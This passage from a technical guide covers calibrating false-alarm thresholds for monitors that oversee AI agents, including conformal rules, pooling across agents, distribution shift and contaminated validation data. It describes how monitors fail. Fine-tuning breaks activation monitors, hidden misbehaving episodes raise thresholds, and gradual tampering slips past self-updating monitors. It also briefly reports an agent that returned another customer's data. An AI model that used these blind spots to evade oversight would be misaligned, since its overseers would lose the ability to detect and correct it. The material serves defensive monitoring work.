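Above the highest score, however, the estimate comes almost entirely from the bump at that score. Halving the bump width lowers the 0.1% threshold from 6.4 to 5.8, even though normal episodes haven't changed. If the highest score rises to 11.8, its bump moves with it, and the 1% threshold rises to about 12.

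Hennhöfer and colleagues state that this option is, strictly speaking, not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee. It can be reasonable for ranking alarms by urgency, since it distinguishes a score of 6 from a score of 50. Using it to set a 0.1% threshold from 40 episodes requires extrapolation, and the main assumption is the bump width.

### Borrowing from other agents

A company that runs many agents may have thousands of normal episodes, but only a few from each agent. *Shrinkage* combines an agent's own average score with the average over all agents. If the agent has n episodes, the estimate is

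(n × own mean + m × population mean) / (n + m).

The constant m is the variance of scores within an agent divided by the variance of mean scores between agents. The population mean gets as much weight in an agent's estimate as m of that agent's episodes would. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.3 within agents and 0.4 between their means, so m is 10.6, and the population mean is 1.1. An agent whose five episodes average 2.4 gets an estimate of 1.5. With 100 episodes and the same average, the estimate would be 2.3.

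Borrowing the spread can save more episodes than borrowing the mean. If all agents have normal scores with the same known standard deviation, the tolerance factor for a 1% budget and 95% confidence falls to 2.326 + 1.645/√n. In the example with two bell curves, this reduces the misses considerably:

| Own episodes | Factor, own spread | Missed | Factor, borrowed spread | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
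| 10 | 3.98 | 73% | 2.85 | 44% |
| 20 | 3.30 | 59% | 2.69 | 38% |
| 40 | 2.94 | 47% | 2.59 | 34% |

A threshold set from ten episodes and the spread of other agents' scores works about as well as one set at the highest of 299 scores. But if this agent's scores vary more than the other agents' do, the threshold will be too low, and ten episodes are unlikely to reveal the extra variation.

The developer of agentnorm decides separately for each detector whether to borrow:

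- **Pool** quantities that are comparable between agents, such as the volume of data returned. The detector shrinks its estimate towards the population.
- **Check a rule** where no history is needed. A run that touches another customer's data breaks an access rule, however often earlier runs did the same.
- **Suppress** the detector where pooling would mislead. A triage agent may make three calls per run and a reporting agent forty, so neither tells us the normal number for the other.

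On real runs of an agent new to the monitor, the pooled volume detector raised no false alarms, while the call-count detector flagged 54% of benign runs. The developer never pools human activity with agent activity, because people and agents use tools so differently.

It is harder to say how strongly to shrink toward the population. The developer varied the weight given to the population 64-fold and still caught every generated attack, but those attacks were too easy to detect for the test to show which weight works best.

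Pooling can also give an acceptable average false-alarm rate when the threshold is wrong for individual agents. Suppose ten agents handle equal numbers of normal episodes and share a threshold at which 1% of all normal episodes raise an alarm. If one agent causes all the alarms, its false-alarm rate is 10%. The other nine have no false alarms, and the shared threshold is probably so high for them that it misses misbehaviour a separate threshold would catch.

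### A larger budget or no alarm

The operator can also keep the strict guarantee but accept a false alarm rate above the 1% budget. With 40 episodes, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 7.2%. For an agent that completes 200 normal episodes a day, this means up to about 14 false alarms a day instead of two. Thresholds set this way have an average true rate of 2.4%, which would cause about five false alarms a day.

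This makes sense if the operator can make each alarm less disruptive. Instead of stopping the run and calling a person, an alarm might trigger a retry or put the run in a queue for later review. It makes less sense if people will stop responding to alarms. agentnorm's developer expects users to mute a monitor within a week if its advertised false alarm rate is 1% but the actual rate is 5%.

Accepting lower confidence helps less than allowing a higher false-alarm rate. With 40 episodes, setting the threshold at the highest score gives 87% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, which some operators might accept, but only 33% confidence that it is at most 1%.

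If neither the budget nor the cost of an alarm can change, the monitor can abstain by using an infinite threshold. It then misses everything, so the operator has to know that it is off. Otherwise, it looks the same as a working monitor that has found nothing. For a run of an unfamiliar version, agentnorm outputs "no anomaly" and a list of the uncalibrated detectors. The operator can then restrict the agent's permissions or review runs by hand until there are enough episodes.

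An abstaining monitor can still rank episodes. If a reviewer reads the two highest-scoring episodes out of 200 each day, the workload is fixed however the scores are distributed. But the review comes too late to stop an episode, and the reviewer has to read two even on days when nothing went wrong.

### The case for and against extrapolation

These are the thresholds that the different methods derive from the same 40 scores:

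| Method | 1% budget | 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal rule | infinite | infinite |
| Highest score | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Normal tolerance factor | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Generalised Pareto, γ from −0.3 to 0.5 | 5.0 to 5.2 | 5.9 to 11.8 |
| Smoothed p-values | 5.4 | 6.4 |

The case for extrapolating is that scores above the maximum aren't all alike. The conformal rule treats scores of 5.3 and 5,000 as equally unremarkable, and hardly anyone who had seen the 40 scores would agree. Without extrapolation, the threshold is infinite and the monitor catches nothing. The dike builders couldn't wait centuries for enough storms, and an operator whose agent changes every week may never collect 299 episodes from one version. Siffer and colleagues similarly argue against rules whose smallest p-value depends on the sample size, because such rules need a huge sample to reach a very low false-alarm rate.

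The argument against this is that the data can't check the assumption for the most suspicious normal episodes, where it matters. On average, 40 episodes include 0.4 from the most suspicious 1% of normal behaviour and 0.04 from the most suspicious 0.1%. A good fit to the other scores is weak evidence that the assumption holds for these rare episodes. The close agreement in the 1% column is also weak evidence, because every method used the same 40 episodes and would miss the same rare outages.

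Experiments don't settle the dispute. Siffer and colleagues used normal noise in their simulation, which suits their method. The agentnorm developer's synthetic runs suggest the opposite, because their result sizes had a heavy tail. In those runs, the threshold for data volume had to be 4.5 standard deviations above the mean to meet a 0.2% budget, compared with 2.9 for a normal distribution.

How far the operator extrapolates matters more than which formula they use. With 40 episodes, a 1% budget requires estimating a quantile that would take 100 episodes to reach, 2.5 times as many as the operator has. An extrapolated threshold is a sensible working choice in that case. A 0.1% budget would take 1,000 episodes, 25 times as many as the operator has, and the threshold then depends largely on the assumption behind the extrapolation.

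Once the operator has fixed an extrapolated threshold, they can test it on new normal episodes. If 299 of them raise no alarm, the threshold is certified for a 1% false-alarm budget at 95% confidence, whatever method produced it. A threshold that meets the budget can still fail this test by chance. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% has only a 41% chance of passing.

### Methods compared

The episode counts below are for a 1% budget, and for 95% confidence where a method offers it.

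| Method | Assumption | Fewest episodes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified rank | Independent episodes | 299 | Abstains with fewer |
| Conformal rule | Exchangeable episodes | 99 | Abstains with fewer; the rate for one validation set can be well over budget |
| Mean and tolerance factor | Normal scores, perhaps after a transformation | 2 by the formula; 20 to 40 in practice | Too many false alarms if the tail is heavy |
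| Median and tolerance factor | The middle scores predict the tail | Somewhat more than with the mean | Ignores rare but normal episodes |
| Parametric Neyman-Pearson | Normal measurements with the same covariance in both classes | 2 by the formula, plus labelled misbehaviour | The threshold can be far too high, or wrong if the model is |
| Generalised Pareto | Smooth tail with a single peak | About 1,000 in published use | A misjudged shape, especially at very small budgets |
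| Leave-one-out, cross- or bootstrap-conformal | Monitor changes little when some episodes are left out | 99, shared with training | No guarantee; false alarms can jump if the monitor is unstable |
| Smoothed p-values | The chosen bump describes the tail | No fixed minimum | The bump width determines the threshold |
| Borrowed spread | Normal scores with the same spread for every agent | About 10 from the agent itself | Too many false alarms for an agent that varies more than the others |
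| Larger budget | Independent episodes | 40 for a 7.2% budget | More false alarms than people can handle |
| Open abstention | None | 0 | Misses all misbehaviour |

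## When validation episodes do not resemble deployment

Every episode count so far assumes that new normal episodes come from the same source as the validation episodes. If an operator certifies a 1% budget with 299 episodes, the guarantee covers only further episodes of the same kind. When the agent or its work changes, normal scores can shift while the threshold stays the same.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists things that can change after deployment: the prompts, the users, the documents a system retrieves, its tools, the model itself and its refusal policy.

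The next table uses the earlier example of two bell curves, N(0,1) for normal episodes and N(3,1) for misbehaving ones, but shifts both by the same amount. The threshold stays at 2.326, which was exactly right for a 1% budget before the shift.

| Shift of all scores | False alarms | Misbehaviour missed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 63% |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 43% |
| 0 | 1% | 25% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 12% |
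| +1 | 9.2% | 5% |

If monitor scores rise by half a standard deviation after validation, false alarms more than triple. A fall of the same size is harder to notice, because the monitor raises fewer alarms while missing more of the episodes it should flag. More validation episodes from before the change would only make the estimate of the old threshold, 2.326, more precise.

The false-alarm rate can also change when only the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a threshold raises alarms on 0.2% of simple tasks and 8% of complex ones. If 10% of the validation tasks are complex, the overall rate is 0.98%, but if half of the deployed tasks are complex, it is 4.1%. In general, if no kind of task is more than c times as common in deployment as in validation, the true rate is at most c times the rate on the validation mix. Here c is 5. An operator who expects a change of this size could certify a budget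 of 0.2% instead of 1%, which takes 1,497 episodes instead of 299. The bound doesn't cover kinds of task that are missing from the validation mix.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested how guardrails that judge an agent's replies by text similarity perform on new tasks. The calibrated threshold raised no alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. If all replies had been independent and later ones had come from the same distribution, this would have limited the false-alarm rate to about 1.5% with 95% confidence. But on legitimate requests with new templates and new source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. An earlier test with shared templates had produced no false alarms. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

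### Testing for a mismatch on AgentDojo

Gao's activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 normal AgentDojo cases, a rate of 18.7% against a budget of 10%. Its threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 validation scores. If the AgentDojo cases resembled the validation episodes, the Beta law would limit the true false-alarm rate to 8.9% with 95% confidence. The observed rate gives an exact 95% interval of 10.6% to 29.3%, which lies entirely above that limit and suggests a mismatch rather than bad luck.

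The Beta law describes the true rate, and the number of alarms among 75 new cases varies around that rate. Combining these two sources of variation gives the *beta-binomial distribution*, which we can calculate by counting ranks. If the old and new scores come from the same source, all 175 are exchangeable, so any 18 places in the sorted list are equally likely to hold any 18 of the scores.

Now look at the 18 highest scores. If they include at most four validation scores, they include at least 14 new ones, and all of those outrank the fifth-highest validation score. If they include five or more validation scores, fewer than 14 new ones can outrank it. So the chance of 14 or more alarms is the chance that 18 scores drawn at random from the 175 include at most four of the 100 validation scores. For a threshold at rank r, with n validation scores, m new ones and k alarms, the chance of k or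 more alarms is

P = Σ C(n, j) C(m, k + r − 1 − j) / C(n + m, k + r − 1), summed over j = 0, …, r − 1.

With n = 100, m = 75, r = 5 and k = 14, P is 0.0017, the 0.17% given earlier. Spreadsheets can calculate this sum as a cumulative hypergeometric probability.

The scores suggest that a few similar cases were responsible for the extra alarms, although the calculation doesn't show how the validation and test cases differed. The same monitor's threshold for a 5% budget was the second-highest validation score, and no normal test case exceeded it. All 14 cases that raised alarms therefore scored between the fifth-highest and second-highest validation scores, where we would expect only about two of the 75. A general rise in scores would probably have pushed some cases above that range. Gao used different user tasks for validation and testing, and AgentDojo combines each user task with several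 attacks, so one or two unfamiliar tasks could account for many of the alarms. If so, the cases weren't independent, and the number of tasks would have been a better value for n than the number of cases.

Any operator can run the same test after deployment:

1. Decide in advance how many new episodes to collect.
2. Review every alarm among them and count the false ones.
3. Calculate the chance of at least that many from the formula.

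For a threshold at the highest of 299 scores and 100 new normal episodes, the chances are:

| False alarms among 100 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 1.5% |

Three false alarms would therefore be good evidence of a mismatch, but fewer would be only weak evidence against one. Even if the true rate had risen to 3%, the operator would see three or more only 58% of the time.

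Comparing all the scores, not just the alarms, can reveal a shift sooner. If normal scores rise by one standard deviation, a t-test on 20 old and 20 new episodes detects the change about 87% of the time, while the 20 new episodes would produce only about two alarms. The comparison also works when scores fall. It can still miss a change confined to the rare, high-scoring episodes that determine the threshold.

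### Image noise

Thai and Nguyen measured the effect of a controlled change on their monitors for product photographs. They set each threshold from four or eight clean photographs of normal items, then added mild corruption to the test photographs only. The nominal budget was 20%. With four reference photographs, the conformal rule can use all of it, but with eight, the highest rate it can aim for within the budget is 1/9, or 11.1%. These are the false-alarm rates on MVTec, a standard collection with 15 product categories:

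| Corruption | Four references (aim 20%) | Eight references (aim 11.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 21.4% | 13.3% |
| Blur | 21.9% | 13.9% |
| JPEG compression | 33.6% | 24.8% |
| Random noise | 34.1% | 28.1% |

On clean test photographs, the false-alarm rate with four references was 21.2%, so noise accounts for most of the excess. Doubling the number of references lowered the false-alarm rate under noise, but the intended rate fell by a larger proportion, so the monitor went from 1.7 to 2.5 times its intended rate.

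A small shift in scores was enough to increase false alarms. Noise raised the score of a typical normal photograph by about 4%, and categories whose scores rose more tended to have a larger increase in false alarms. On a second collection, VisA, noise barely changed the typical score, and with four references the false alarm rate stayed between 13% and 15% under all four corruptions. Whether a change matters therefore depends on how much it moves the monitor's scores. An operator can measure this without any examples of misbehaviour by running the same tasks before and after a planned change, such as a new prompt.

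### Ten similar episodes and ten varied ones

In the experiment where monitors learned the normal range of many statistics from reference episodes, Cao and colleagues compared ten episodes chosen to be alike with ten chosen to span the range of normal outcomes. The experiment's second task was service autoscaling, in which a program adds and removes instances of a simulated online service to keep it within its targets.

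| Ten reference episodes | False alarms, Seaquest | False alarms, service autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be alike | 10% | 18% |
| Chosen to be varied | 6% | 1% |

Nothing in the environment had changed, so every alarm was due to a normal range that was too narrow. On Seaquest, ten similar episodes did no better than the five ordinary ones in the earlier comparison, which gave 9.4%. So the variety of episodes can matter as much as their number. An operator who runs 40 validation episodes in one afternoon, with one user and one type of request, may have a set much like those ten.

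The simplest way to get variety in the right proportions is to draw episodes at random from real traffic. Sixty random episodes have a 95% chance of including at least one from a condition that affects 5% of the traffic. If real traffic isn't available yet, the operator can list the expected tasks, users and tools and draw some episodes from each group. Adding extra unusual episodes usually raises the threshold, which tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses. The exact guarantee then applies to the constructed mix, not to real traffic.

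A different score can also reduce the need for variety. Cao and colleagues changed the environment in ways that didn't stop some programs from working, and counted how often each monitor raised an unnecessary alarm. They compared the monitor of many statistics with a simple rule that alarms when a program's number of successes falls below half its usual average. These are the results for programs written by Codex:

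| Task | Unnecessary alarms, many statistics | Unnecessary alarms, success rule | Failures missed, many statistics | Failures missed, success rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 69% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Kangaroo, another arcade game | 58% | 0% | 18% | 9% |
| Service autoscaling | 52% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The success rule reacts much less to harmless changes and catches nearly as many failures overall. But it needs a measure of success that the monitor can read during the run, and many agent tasks have none. It would also miss an agent that completes its task while doing something forbidden.

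### New versions and unfamiliar agents

agentnorm's developer reports that, in a live deployment, a monitor fitted on one group of agents raised an alarm on every benign run of an agent it had never seen. The detector for unfamiliar tools caused these alarms because it treated every tool the new agent used as unfamiliar.

To fix this, the developer chose between pooling, checking a fixed rule and suppressing, as described earlier. They pooled the tool detector and suppressed the call-count detector. None of the benign runs then raised an alarm, but the suppressed detector can't catch anything.

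After any change of prompt, model or permitted tools, agentnorm starts a new baseline. This avoids a flood of false alarms after each release, but it also resets n to zero.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests whether monitors that read a model's internal activations still work after the model is updated. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, left most monitors intact, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. The activations usually still contained the information the monitor needed, but in a different direction from the one it read. Realigning the activations sometimes repaired the monitor without new labels. The paper recommends revalidating by default whenever the weights change, because the failure goes unnoticed until someone tests the monitor again. A repaired monitor produces new scores, so its threshold needs new validation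 episodes too.

An operator who uses a model through a provider's API may not know that it has changed. agentnorm includes a test for this based on *canary prompts*, a fixed set of prompts whose outputs the operator records and later collects again. The test compares the style of the old and new outputs, and then randomly swaps old and new within each prompt to see how large a difference chance would produce. The developer tried it on pairs of different models at a 5% significance level:

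| Models compared | 5 prompts | 10 prompts | 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Nova Pro | 0% detected | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nova Lite | 0% detected | 47% | 96% |

With five prompts, the test can never detect a change because there are only 16 distinct ways of swapping, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%. When the same model received different retrieved documents, the test reported a change at most 2% of the time, although different documents could alter an agent's behaviour and its scores. Two versions of one model may also be harder to tell apart than models from different companies.

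### Misbehaviour among the validation episodes

A validation episode is only believed to be normal. On the platform from which agentnorm was extracted, the library detected that an agent working for one customer had returned another customer's data, because the model could choose whose records to request. If episodes like this enter the validation set unnoticed, the monitor learns to accept them.

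If a share c of the collected episodes contain hidden misbehaviour, the chance that at least one of n does is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ:

| Share with hidden misbehaviour | 40 episodes | 299 episodes | 473 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 26% | 38% |
| 1% | 33% | 95% | 99% |

Larger validation sets are therefore more likely to be contaminated. A hidden misbehaving episode does the most harm when the threshold is the highest validation score and that episode sets it, because the monitor raises no alarm for any future episode that scores the same or lower. In the example with two bell curves, one misbehaving episode among 299 has about a 55% chance of having the highest score. If 0.1% of episodes contain misbehaviour, a misbehaving episode sets the threshold in about 15% of validation sets. The monitor then misses about 70% of similar misbehaviour, compared with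 45% when all the validation episodes are normal.

Setting the threshold at the second-highest of 473 scores limits the effect of a single outlier, whether it is a hidden episode or an odd normal one. At 0.1% contamination, the chance of two or more hidden episodes among the 473 is 8%.

Contamination, meaning misbehaving episodes hidden among the normal validation episodes, usually doesn't cause extra false alarms. If misbehaving episodes tend to score higher than normal ones, replacing them with normal episodes would lower some scores, and the threshold would fall or stay the same. The contaminated threshold is therefore at least as high as the clean one. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds the same pattern in theory and in experiments, where contamination tends to make detectors too conservative, so they miss more outliers. An operator who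 tracks only false alarms would not notice the problem.

Deleting the highest scores to fix this also deletes normal episodes. If all 299 validation episodes were normal, and an operator removes the top five scores without looking at them and uses the next one as the threshold, the true false-alarm rate has a 92% chance of exceeding 1%. The same paper studies a more careful approach, in which the detector picks out the most suspicious reference cases, people label a limited number, and only confirmed outliers are removed.

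To set a threshold at the maximum, the operator can review episodes from the highest score downwards, stop at the first one confirmed to be normal, and use its score. This is the highest normal score if the reviewers judge every episode correctly, and finding it often takes only one or two reviews. Misbehaving episodes with low scores may remain in the set and inflate n slightly. If five of 299 episodes are misbehaving, the operator has 294 normal ones, and the confidence falls only from 95.0% to 94.8%. The larger risk is a reviewer who doesn't recognise the misbehaviour. Fixed access rules, which need no history, are useful here.

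### Watching the alarm rate without inflating errors

An operator who suspects that conditions have changed will want to check the alarm rate often, but each check is another opportunity for chance to produce a significant result. In the agentnorm simulation described earlier, testing after every run at a nominal 5% error rate wrongly reported a rise in 35% of stable streams. Waiting for 100 runs before the first test only reduced that share to 30%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes the same weakness in common drift detectors. One of them, ADWIN, limits false alarms within each window of data, but the number of tests keeps growing with the stream.

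*Anytime-valid* tests avoid the problem. agentnorm's version keeps a running measure of how much better the observed alarms fit a range of higher rates than the baseline rate. If the true rate is still at the baseline, this measure has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality, which E-valuator also used. The operator can therefore check the measure after every run and stop when it reaches 20. In the simulation, this method wrongly reported a rise in 3.1% of stable streams.

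The price is a slower response. This table shows the median number of runs needed to notice that an alarm rate has doubled from 1% to 2%:

| Runs before the change | Anytime-valid test | Ordinary test repeated after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 879 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 1,460 | 781 |
| 5,000 | 2,724 | 1,553 |

For an agent that completes 200 episodes a day, the delays for the anytime-valid test range from about four days to two weeks. A long stable history makes the test slower because it counts as evidence that the rate hasn't changed.

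A higher alarm rate may mean that normal behaviour has shifted or that the agent is misbehaving more often, and only a review of the alarms can show which. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about agents that improve themselves, treats an alert from a shift detector as a reason to reassess, but does not treat the absence of an alert as proof that old guarantees still hold. Its suggestions after a material shift include collecting a new representative sample or requiring more human review.

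According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a deployment can change its model, score or threshold any number of times and keep one overall false-alarm guarantee if each certification attempt uses part of a fixed error allowance. For twelve monthly recalibrations, a simple version divides δ = 5% by 12, so each new threshold for a 1% false-alarm budget needs 546 episodes instead of 299.

### Thresholds that update themselves

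Some monitors update the threshold automatically as new scores arrive. *Online Adaptive Anomaly Thresholding with Confidence Sequences* (Sun, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2024) uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with high probability, all contain the true quantile. The monitor raises an alarm for a score above the current interval, treats a score below it as normal, and makes no decision about a score inside it. The interval narrows as data accumulate, so the share of undecided cases shrinks towards zero on a stable stream.

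The method detects changes by comparing an interval from earlier scores with one from recent scores. If the two don't overlap, it discards the old scores and starts again. The detection delay grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the shift in percentiles. For a shift of two percentage points, 1/Δ² is 2,500, which suggests a delay of thousands of episodes. The method can also start from older data, but it uses them only while their interval overlaps with the one from the current stream. An operator could treat validation episodes from a previous version of an agent in the same way.

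However, Sun and colleagues define an anomaly as a score in the top share of the *current* stream, whatever caused it. This differs from limiting false alarms among normal episodes. Suppose an update makes an agent misbehave in 30% of its episodes, all of which score higher than the normal ones. A threshold that follows the top 1% of all scores rises until it catches only one in 30 of the misbehaving episodes and treats the rest as normal.

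Updating the threshold only on episodes that raised no alarm keeps obvious misbehaviour out of the data, but it also discards the highest normal scores, which pushes the threshold too low. If an operator recalculates a 1% threshold this way every month, the false-alarm rate rises to about 2% after the first update and 12% after the twelfth, even with unlimited data and an unchanged agent. Reviewers therefore have to put the episodes that raised false alarms back into the data.

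Excluding alarms also doesn't stop an attacker who moves slowly. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, built a monitor for agents that schedule engine maintenance. It compares each prediction of an engine's remaining life with earlier predictions that it accepted. An attacker who tampers with the sensors once, without triggering the monitor, can cause unnecessary maintenance in 4.6% of cases where the engine is healthy. An attacker who tampers continually, in steps just small enough to pass, succeeds in 64% of them, because each accepted prediction joins the history used to check the next.

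Their experiments also show how to calibrate a monitor that updates itself. When they set the threshold from individual predictions, one version flagged 14% of clean predictions against a target of 5%. The monitor left rejected predictions out of its history, so it compared later ones with outdated values and often rejected them too. Running the updating monitor over each engine's whole record, and counting each engine as one calibration example, lowered the rate to 3.4%. At a 5% target, this method needs at least 19 engine records, the same minimum as the conformal rule. The guarantee still holds only if those engines resemble the ones in service.
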